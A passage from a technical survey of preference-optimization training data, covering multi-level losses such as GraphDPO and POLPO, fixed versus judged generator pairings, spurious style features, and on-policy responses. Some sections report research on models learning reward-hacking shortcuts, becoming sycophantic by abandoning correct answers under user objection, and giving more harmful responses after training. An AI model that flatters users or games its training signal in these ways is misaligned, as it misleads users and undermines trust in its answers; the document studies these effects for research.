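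This raised the average accuracy of the base model Qwen3-1.7B on five benchmarks from 22.0% to 24.7%. Without the extra part, the average was 21.8%. However, 2 of the 2.7 points come from one 30-problem competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 0% to 10%, a gain of three problems.

GraphDPO, introduced by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, allows more than two levels. It compares each response with all those at lower levels and makes no comparison between responses at the same level. If $N(i)$ is the set of responses that $i$ beats, its loss is

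$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} e^{u_j}}$$

averaged over the responses that beat at least one other. One of their examples has eight programs, of which two pass all the tests, three pass 60% and three pass none. This gives 21 comparisons. Splitting the programs into correct and incorrect would give only 12, with nothing to separate a partly working program from a useless one.

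With only two levels, GraphDPO is the same as the Softmax loss. This matters for the results, in which each method used eight fresh samples per prompt and two 4B Qwen models served as starting points:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| MPO | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
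| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, an answer is either right or wrong, so the gains there come from the Softmax loss, not the graph. Leng and colleagues found no such advantage for Softmax over MPO. PRO's weaker results are easier to explain, because it has to rank equally good solutions arbitrarily.

Only APPS tests the additional levels. Liu and colleagues report larger improvements over the starting model on test problems where that model's eight attempts fell into more levels, from 16.8 points for two levels to 36.2 for four or more. But the two-level group of 329 problems must include many with only one level, because fewer than half of the 400 problems had two or more. A problem has one level when all eight attempts did equally well, so the group includes any problems that the model already solved every time. The group with four or more levels has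 only 13 problems. The comparison may only show that a model improves most on problems it can partly solve.

Levels based on the share of tests passed also hide cases where each of two responses passes a test that the other fails. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3 and program C passes only test 1. A passes more tests than B, but fails the one that B passes. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, count one response as better only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. By this rule, A is better than C, but B can't be ranked against either.

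POLPO adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the rankings that agree with the known comparisons. Three rankings put A above C, with B in any position, and their probabilities add up to $e^{u_A}/(e^{u_A} + e^{u_C})$. B drops out, so the loss is the DPO loss for A and C.

With more comparisons, POLPO and GraphDPO differ. In the earlier group of four, the probability that both chosen responses rank above both rejected ones is 0.240. GraphDPO's two terms correspond to the probabilities that each chosen response ranks above both rejected ones, which are 0.451 and 0.378, and their product is 0.170. Multiplying them treats the two events as independent, but when one chosen response ranks above both rejected ones, the other is more likely to do so too.

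Yamashita and colleagues also tested GraphDPO separately, using their stricter comparisons instead of levels. They included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how its reward compares with the average for responses to the same prompt. The reward was the share of requirements met. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every requirement.

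| Training | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS, introductory | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
| DPO on all comparable pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 | 59.6 | 89.7 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

GraphDPO did worse than GRPO on the programming tasks (MBPP and APPS), although Liu and colleagues had found GraphDPO better. It did better than GRPO on the two instruction-following tasks, IFM5 and MulDimIF. POLPO had the highest average throughout, but some of its leads are small. DPO trained on all comparable pairs came within 0.3 points of it on IFM5, and the 4B results on MBPP differ by little more than the variation between training runs. The APPS results come from a single run.

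The stricter comparisons can also leave a group with no training signal. If every program passes a test that each of the others fails, no program beats another and the POLPO loss is zero, even though none is correct.

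## Whether both responses should come from the same model

The experiments so far drew their responses from anything between one model and 17. Dataset builders usually arrange the generators in one of three ways:

- One generator writes both responses, and a labeller decides which is better. Xiao and colleagues trained on pairs of this kind.
- One model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. In a fixed pairing like this, which Geng and colleagues used with large and small Qwen models, nobody has to compare the individual responses.
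- Several models form a pool, and a labeller compares their responses, so any of them can fill either role. UltraFeedback's responses came from such a pool.

A fixed pairing, in which the larger model's response is always preferred, costs the least to label, but the label then depends only on which model wrote the response. If the larger model tends to use bullet points and the smaller one doesn't, every pair that shows this difference rewards bullet points, whether or not they improve the answer. The policy can lower the loss by learning the larger model's habits, and may learn little about quality.

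### How well a habit predicts the label

In the formula of Pan and colleagues, the best implicit reward is $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ plus a constant, where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, these are the distributions of the two models. The reward is then high for any response that the first model would have been much more likely to write than the second, and quality affects it only as far as it helps to tell the two models apart.

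Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how much a single spurious feature gives away. A spurious feature is a property, such as bold text, that predicts the label without making the response better. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have the feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Someone who sees only this feature guesses that the response with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. The guess is right with probability

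$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

The absolute value covers features that are more common in rejected responses, where the guesser bets the other way.

Suppose one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, and a feature appears in 80% of the first model's responses and 30% of the second's. Guessing that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and flipping a coin when both or neither have it, gives the right answer for 75% of pairs. In 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), only the chosen response has the feature, so the guess is right. In 6%, only the rejected response has it, so the guess is wrong. The remaining 38% are ties, and the coin flip gets half of them right, which adds 19 percentage points to the 56. Three independent features with the same rates would together predict the label 90% of the time.

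A larger dataset doesn't help, because the gap between the two rates stays the same. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the chosen generator shows the feature in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its other answers, while the rejected generator shows it in 30% and 80%. If half the prompts are mathematical, both rates are 55% overall and the feature looks harmless. But the policy is conditioned on the prompt, so it can learn to show the feature more often in mathematics answers and less often elsewhere.

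The formula holds without Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two generators write independently, because the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one has it, always equals $p_c - p_r$. The formula therefore applies to any preference dataset, including one from a single generator. Using one generator for both responses removes only the differences that exist before anyone labels the pairs. If a judge favours bullet points, they will still be more common among the chosen responses.

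Pooling responses from several models falls between these cases. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) used a reward model to compare responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and about 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma. If 80% of Gemma's responses and 30% of Mistral's had some feature, it would appear in 65% of the chosen responses and 45% of the rejected ones. Using that feature alone to guess which response was chosen would be 60% accurate, compared with 75% if every chosen response came from Gemma and every rejected one from Mistral. With more models of similar quality, the gap between chosen and rejected responses should shrink further. It won't disappear if the better models share a tendency, such as writing longer answers, and Curci and colleagues do not resolve this case.

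Style that predicts the label does harm through what the policy learns from it. Under the formula of Pan and colleagues, a policy that initially showed the feature half the time would end up showing it 90% of the time at $\beta = 1$, more often than the generator it learned from, and 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. Learning style can also limit what else the policy learns. A pair's gradient weight shrinks once the policy can separate the two responses, so if formatting is enough to separate them, the policy learns little about correctness from that pair.

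### Fixed pairs against a judged pool

To test the argument, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The original responses came from many models, and a judge model ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of a fixed pair of models, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. They did this with five different pairs. The table shows how each dataset changed the scores of the SFT version of OLMo-2-1B, in percentage points. The average also includes TruthfulQA and MATH-500.

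| Training data | IFEval | GSM8K | Average of 4 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 61.63% | 51.86% | 38.75% |
| Judged pool | +7.79 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | +1.08 | +1.21 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | +0.24 | +1.29 | +0.46 |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-1B | −0.48 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B over Gemma-2-9B | −1.08 | +0.91 | −0.53 |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-1B | −1.32 | −0.45 | −0.88 |

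The judged pool raised the score by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Curci and colleagues also compared the judged pool with the fixed pair of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B on six other starting models. The judged pool did better on all six, and the fixed pair made three of them worse than before training.

Style may not explain all of this. In the three pairs that lowered the average for OLMo-2-1B, even the rejected responses came from models that beat the starting model on GSM8K (the Instruct version of OLMo-2-1B scores 67.5% and Gemma-2-9B 79.5%). Geng and colleagues had already suggested that training works less well when the rejected response is much better than the model's own responses. This could explain the losses, but even the best Qwen pair fell about four points short of the judged pool.

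Length predicted the label in some of the fixed pairs. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and in 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the judged pool. The two OLMo pairs had no such bias (48% and 44%), but they did no better.

Curci and colleagues therefore looked for differences in formatting. They described each answer to a set of school mathematics problems with 11 measurements, such as whether it contained bold text, a numbered list or a boxed final answer. A simple classifier then used only these measurements to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random chosen response a higher score than a random rejected one, was 83% for one of the OLMo pairs and 100% for another fixed pair. They give no figure for the judged pool, so it is unclear how much of this separation the fixed pairing caused.

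The training statistics support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The policy's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response about 27 percentage points more often on the fixed pairs than on the judged pool. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the better ranking did not lead to better benchmark scores. They argue that the quality difference is the same in both datasets. But the datasets contain different responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model's answer may be easier to tell from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's on quality alone.

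A better test is to increase the number of generators without adding a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores. For each prompt they drew two tiers at random, then one model from each, and chose the response from the higher tier. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Fixed pairs, average of five | Nine generators, no judge | Judged pool |
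|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three models, nine generators recovered 16% to 39% of the difference between fixed pairs and the judged pool. Mistral did not benefit. Most of the improvement was on IFEval. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on that benchmark but lost about 3 on both GSM8K and MBPP. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to set the tiers. No test question entered the training data, but choosing generators that follow instructions well could improve instruction-following for reasons unrelated to diversity.

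Generator diversity probably helps, but most of the judged pool's advantage remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the judge checking each pair, because a higher-tier model sometimes writes the worse answer, and without a judge those pairs are mislabelled.

### Measuring useful and useless differences

Huang and Goyal propose a score for individual pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM). It compares how much better the chosen response is with how different the two responses are overall:

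$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if a small change to the text makes a large difference to its quality. If the labeller chose the worse response, the score is negative.

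All five datasets use prompts from UltraFeedback, and three models were trained on each: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B. The single-generator datasets pair the best and worst of five samples. The mixed datasets pair one response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B. The table covers the two Llama models. Win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval, and DCRM values are in units of $10^{-5}$.

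| Source of responses | DCRM, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | DCRM, Llama-3.2-1B | Win rate, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.6% | – | 14.2% |
| Both from the trained model | 4.54 | 22.4% | 7.53 | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma | 2.87 | 15.9% | 3.15 | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral | 1.59 | 15.5% | 1.68 | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 1.13 | 14.1% | 1.17 | 20.0% |
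| Gemma always over Mistral | 0.43 | 13.3% | 0.44 | 10.3% |

The last two rows contain the same responses with different labels. Always choosing Gemma's response reverses about 30% of the reward model's labels, and this halved the win rate of Llama-3.2-1B and left it below its starting point. Chosen responses contained more emojis, and so did the trained model's answers. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, always choosing Gemma's response also hurt Llama-2-7B, but Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better this way than with the reward model's labels (14.9% against 13.6%).

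This experiment is the cleanest comparison of fixed and judged labels because it holds the text constant, but it still changes two things at once. Fixing the labels makes the generator a perfect predictor of which response is chosen, and it also means that the reward model scores the chosen response lower in 30% of pairs. Reversing a random 30% of the reward model's labels would show how much damage the wrong labels do when the generator isn't a perfect predictor.

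The advantage of using a single generator for both responses is less certain. The single-generator datasets used the best and worst of five samples, whereas the mixed ones had only two responses to compare, and Xiao and colleagues had found five samples much better than two. Even with more samples to choose from, the pairs written by Mistral alone did only slightly better than the judged mixture on Llama-2-7B and slightly worse on Llama-3.2-1B.

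Across a larger set of runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to select the highest-scoring pair from each prompt's existing responses. On Llama-3.2-1B's own samples, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%, but on Llama-2-7B's own samples it made almost no difference. Selecting from the mixture of Gemma and Mistral responses raised Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 20.0% to 24.5%, though this selection drew on several responses from each model rather than one. Leaving the reward margin out of the score lowered Llama-2-7B's win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, because the selected responses then also differed little in quality.

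DCRM does not measure whether the same difference recurs across pairs. In the mixed datasets, the two responses were about 540 edits apart on average. Adding one emoji to every chosen response would change the edit distance by about one, which would barely affect DCRM. But the policy could then use the emoji to identify nearly every chosen response. Someone building a dataset could use DCRM to check individual pairs and a style classifier to check the whole set for recurring differences.

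### Why fixed pairs worked for Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, used fixed pairs on a large scale and reported clear gains. Their reasoning models, called Olmo 3 Think, trained on pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. These are the results for a development version with 7 billion parameters:

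| Model | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| + SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| + DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points, with the largest gains in mathematics and programming, while training the model to imitate the chosen responses lowered every score. This agrees with the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when imitating the better one no longer helps.

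The developers trained the general chat models, Olmo 3 Instruct, on two kinds of pairs in roughly equal numbers. One kind came from the same two Qwen models, with their step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. For the other, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. During the DPO stage, the 7B model's score on MATH rose from 65.1 to 79.6 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3. These gains come from the mixture, so they don't show what the Qwen pairs achieve alone, but the developers report that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

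For the judged half, the developers first modernised an older recipe with a stronger judge and a diverse pool of newer generators, but the resulting pairs did no better than the old dataset, or even did worse. They suspected that most of the new generators were so good that chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. To widen the gap, they included responses from weaker models for every prompt and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

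These results conflict less with those of Curci and colleagues than they seem to, because the two groups made different comparisons. The Olmo 3 developers compared their reasoning model before and after DPO and found that it improved. Curci and colleagues compared fixed pairs mainly with a judged pool. Some of their models also improved with fixed pairs, including Gemma-2-2B, which gained 1.64 points when trained to prefer Qwen3-4B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's. A judged pool might have helped Olmo 3 Think even more, but the developers explain that there were too few open reasoning models to form one.

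The gains also depend on the task. Olmo 3 Think's score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell by 4.5 points after training on fixed pairs. OLMo-2-1B's IFEval score also dropped more than its other scores when it trained on fixed pairs instead of the judged pool. Olmo 3 Think improved at mathematics and programming, possibly because a 0.6-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes in a long reasoning trace, and the policy can learn from them. When the answers are short, more of the difference between them may be style. The results of Geng and colleagues don't fully fit this explanation, since their pairs from two small Qwen models improved IFEval.

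The training settings may also matter. Curci and colleagues found that fixed pairs often damaged their models at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and that the best results frequently came at $10^{-7}$. They regard this sensitivity as further evidence of a shortcut. They also generated the responses at a temperature of 0.2, where a model mostly repeats its most likely phrasing. This probably made each generator's patterns more regular, and so easier to detect, than they would be at the higher temperatures common in DPO datasets. Repeating the experiment at a temperature of 1 would test this.

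Length could be another factor. The Olmo 3 developers noticed that the larger Qwen model wrote longer answers, so they removed from the Instruct data any chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Curci and colleagues used a version of the DPO loss that divides by length. Since their OLMo pairs had no length bias and still did badly, a similar filter would probably not have closed the gap.

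### Safety and the choice of generator

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared all three arrangements on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In one set of experiments, they trained the models on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested general ability. In another, they used 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and tested how the models responded to 100 harmful requests.

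The choice of generators made little difference on the general tests, with each model's average over five benchmarks varying by at most 2 points. A few individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but 37% after training to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own. Its TruthfulQA score was 11 points higher with the GPT-4o pairs than with the UltraFeedback pairs.

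The safety results differed much more. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the response the worst possible harmfulness rating. The averages are over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, best by reward model | Trained model, worst by reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best of 11 models by reward model | Worst of the same 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
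| Original dataset, human labels | Original dataset, human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of six similar models by reward model | Worst of the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o | Trained model | 54% | 30–66% |
| Larger model | Trained model | 55% | 33–69% |
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Trained model | 57% | 31–69% |

Pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the safest results for all six models. The judged pools came next, and the fixed pairings were far behind. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, but slowly on the self-written pairs. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences instead of safety.

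Wrong labels are another possible explanation for the damage, as they are in the Gemma and Mistral experiment. A reward model checked the self-written and pooled pairs, but nobody checked the fixed ones. GPT-4o's answer might be better written without being safer. If the trained model had refused a harmful request, pairing its refusal with a more forthcoming answer would teach it to refuse less.

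Removing superficial differences between the chosen and rejected responses did not clearly help. Wang and colleagues started with one of the fixed pairings, which had led to harmful responses to 51% of the requests. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 requests, the standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. The policy could have relied on some other difference between the responses, especially since each run removed only one kind, but nobody has identified which features caused the harmful responses.

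Across the models and datasets, safety was best when the chosen and rejected responses were moderately separable, and easily separable pairs were not always the worst. Safety was also somewhat worse when a linear classifier could hardly tell chosen from rejected responses, perhaps because those pairs differed too little in safety for the model to learn from.

The findings in *More is Less*, by Wang and colleagues, are consistent with those of Curci and colleagues wherever the two studies test the same thing. Both found a judged pool better than a fixed pairing. Wang and colleagues also report that a single generator is safer still, an arrangement that Curci and colleagues, who recommend more generators, did not test. The formula for spurious features also suggests this ranking, because the generator does not predict the label when one model writes both responses, partly predicts it when a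 pool does, and fully predicts it when the pairing is fixed.

The results on general benchmarks are harder to reconcile, since Wang and colleagues saw almost no effect and Curci and colleagues saw differences of several points. The choice of tests probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues used ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande, which mostly test knowledge and common sense with multiple-choice questions. Curci and colleagues found the largest differences on IFEval, where the model has to write its own response. Wang and colleagues also trained on 10,000 pairs, while Curci and colleagues used up to 128,000.

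### Traits that no single pair shows

A policy can learn more than style from a fixed pairing. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the tested models answered correctly, then replied with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

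For the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct, this rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each half of the DPO data separately. Training on the judged pool gave a rate of 21%. Training on the fixed pairs, where Qwen3-32B's response is always chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, gave 38%, and reversing the labels on those pairs gave 0.6%.

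The reversed run also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56% after SFT to 39%, partly because a fifth of the model's answers reached the length limit before naming an option. A milder reversal, which preferred Llama-3.2-1B's responses to Llama-3.1-8B's, is better evidence because it lowered the sycophancy rate to 5% and MMLU accuracy only to 54%.

None of this came from examples of sycophancy in the data. Only 4% of the pairs involved a multi-turn conversation, and the user corrected a factual claim in just 11 pairs. In a judge model's ratings, chosen responses agreed with the user's opinions slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the rejected one about nine times out of ten.

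Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the difference between the two generators. They measured each generator's rate of sycophantic agreement, $s_c$ for the one that wrote the chosen responses and $s_r$ for the one that wrote the rejected responses, and used $\ln(s_c/s_r)$ to predict the trained model's rate. They treat this log ratio as a rough version of the best implicit reward for a fixed pairing, for one kind of behaviour. The table shows some of their pairings.

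| Chosen over rejected | Rate of chosen generator | Rate of rejected generator | Log-ratio | Rate of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B over Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
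| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The log-ratio explained most of the variation between the trained models ($R^2 = 0.76$). The chosen generator's own rate is a poor guide to the trained model's rate. Qwen3-32B gave way in 13.6% of conversations, but the model trained to prefer its responses to Qwen3-0.6B's gave way in 38.1%. In the experiment with bold headings, the trained model also went far beyond the chosen responses.

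Model size could also explain the effect, because the larger models were usually more sycophantic. Across the 16 pairings in the full results, which generator was more sycophantic correctly predicts whether the trained model's sycophancy rate rose or fell in 14 cases, and which was larger also does so in 14. The results conflict in the families where these two predictions differ. OLMo-2-7B is more sycophantic than OLMo-2-32B, and the trained model's rate rose when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses. But Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and the rate doubled when the larger model wrote them. The two Qwen models differ by only 1.4 points, so this exception is weaker evidence, but some of the effect may come from a general preference for more capable models.

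Blank and colleagues compared a model's internal activations before and after DPO, then looked for training pairs that push in the same direction as that change. Removing the 60,000 pairs with the closest match did not reduce sycophancy. They also trained on the 25,000 fixed pairs that another method identified as most likely to cause it. With Olmo 3's training settings, the resulting model was no more sycophantic than one trained on a random 25,000.

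Training on random subsets shows why filtering fails. The rate was 14% with 10,000 of the fixed pairs and 27% with 50,000, and 75,000 were enough to match the official DPO model. If any 75,000 pairs can produce the effect, removing 60,000 from a dataset of about 260,000 leaves more than enough. Each pair seems to contribute a little, as one would expect if the policy is learning which generator to resemble.

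The effect also appeared with Tülu 3 and with losses other than DPO. The original DPO stage of Tülu 3, which used judged responses from a pool, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with fixed pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. Six other losses that contrast chosen with rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Plain SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much of that increase seems to come from the contrast with the rejected responses.

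The rise after DPO appeared only when the user objected without proposing an alternative. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo 3 model already gave way in 97.5% of conversations before DPO, and in 96.7% afterwards.

The models trained on the two halves of the Olmo 3 data had almost the same MMLU accuracy, 57.7% for the fixed pairs and 57.2% for the judged pool. Running both models on IFEval and the other tests that Curci and colleagues used would show directly whether fixed pairing has drawbacks for Olmo 3 other than sycophancy.

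Blank and colleagues recommend either using generators with similar rates of sycophancy or having a judge select from a large pool. The first option requires testing two models before they write any responses. This takes much less work than training on the pairs and then searching them for the cause of a problem, but it only works for behaviours that someone has thought to test.

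## Whether the model being trained should write the responses

A single model can write both responses in a pair without being the model in training. The safest models in *More is Less* learned from pairs they had written themselves, but Wang and colleagues did not try pairs written entirely by a single other model, so their results can't show whether it matters which model writes both responses.

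On-policy responses contain the mistakes that the model makes. If a model invents a reference in 20% of its answers, exactly one of two answers to the same prompt will contain an invented reference 32% of the time. A labeller who notices it will create a pair that trains the model against this mistake. Another model's answers may contain different mistakes.

Training against a mistake also achieves more if the model is likely to make it. If training divides the odds of a mistake by ten, one that appears in 20% of answers falls to 2.4%, while one that appears in 0.1% of answers falls to 0.01%. Users will notice the first change but not the second, even though the DPO loss can be the same in both cases.

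Zhao and colleagues similarly note in their survey that comparing the current policy's own responses reveals ranking errors that a fixed dataset may hide. The drawback, they add, is that training can only use what the model produces, so it mostly reshapes existing behaviour.

### The case made in 2024

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an influential early case for training on the model's own responses in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They found that fine-tuning methods generally work better if they sample from the current policy, or if they lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO does and SFT does not. Sampling from the policy helped most when the reference model seldom wrote the best responses.

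They first showed this in a toy problem, where each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked at strings that the reference model rarely produced, and another peaked near its most common ones. With the same total number of samples, drawing small batches from recent versions of the policy worked better than drawing large batches that went out of date. The difference was much smaller when the reward peaked near the reference model's most common strings.

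Language models behaved in the same way. Newer samples sped up learning when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, but the age of the samples hardly mattered when the reward favoured responses of average length. Newer samples also gave better results with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model that imitated human preferences. However, PPO, a reinforcement learning method, did about as well reusing each batch for eight updates as using it for only one.

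In these comparisons, the older samples also came from the model being trained. Both the old and the new samples were therefore on-policy by the looser definition that suits DPO datasets, and the experiments test how recent the responses should be, not which model should write them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves an advantage for DPO with new samples after each update, but this result has the same limitation because the offline learner also samples only from the base policy.

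More recent studies have compared a model's own responses with those of other models, using DPO itself. Their results depend on which model is being trained.

### The vanishing-gradient argument

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for on-policy responses in *P²-DPO*, which trains vision-language models to stop describing things that are not in the image. They argue that DPO can hardly learn from a chosen response that the reference model would almost never write. As the reference probability approaches zero, the ratio of policy to reference probability grows without limit, and so does the chosen response's implicit reward. The pair's gradient weight then approaches zero, and so does the whole update.

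At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the weight is one half whether the response has a probability of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-500}$. The argument therefore doesn't apply at that step, because it requires the policy's probability to stay fixed while the reference probability shrinks.

The rest of the gradient is, if anything, larger for an unlikely response. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.1 for a token at 90%.

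Part of the argument does hold later in training. For example, the reference model might give a 400-token chosen response a log-probability of −800, when its own responses of that length have log-probabilities around −200. The table shows how the gradient weight changes as the chosen response becomes more likely, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response's log-probability held fixed.

| Log-probability of chosen response | Typical probability per token | Implicit reward | Gradient weight |
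|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 13.5% | 0 | 0.500 |
| −780 | 14.2% | 2 | 0.119 |
| −750 | 15.3% | 5 | 0.007 |
| −200 | 60.7% | 60 | $9 \times 10^{-27}$ |

In the second row, the response has become almost 500 million times more likely and the weight has fallen by three quarters. But the typical probability per token has risen by less than one percentage point, and the model is still nowhere near writing such a response. The gradient fades only because the pair counts as learned under the loss. A smaller $\beta$ delays this. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weight in the second row would be 0.45.

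This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses. Such pairs may still be useful, since a model can learn from a response without becoming likely to repeat it word for word.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the policy can never learn a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. This is true of the ideal policy $\pi^*$, which multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. In practice, a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the problem is again one of degree.

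Their definition of on-policy has a related problem. It counts a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model is above some small constant. A 400-token response that the model wrote itself, with a log-probability of −200, has a probability of about $10^{-87}$. Any threshold low enough to include it would also include many short responses that the model would practically never write.

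As evidence, they measured how strongly the base model favoured the chosen response in each pair. The average was −58.5 for pairs that people had corrected, and 12.4 and 45.6 for the two kinds of pair in their method. They took these measurements before training, so the figures don't show how much a model learns from the pairs. The method discards pairs whose two log-probabilities differ by too much or too little, which may have affected the averages.

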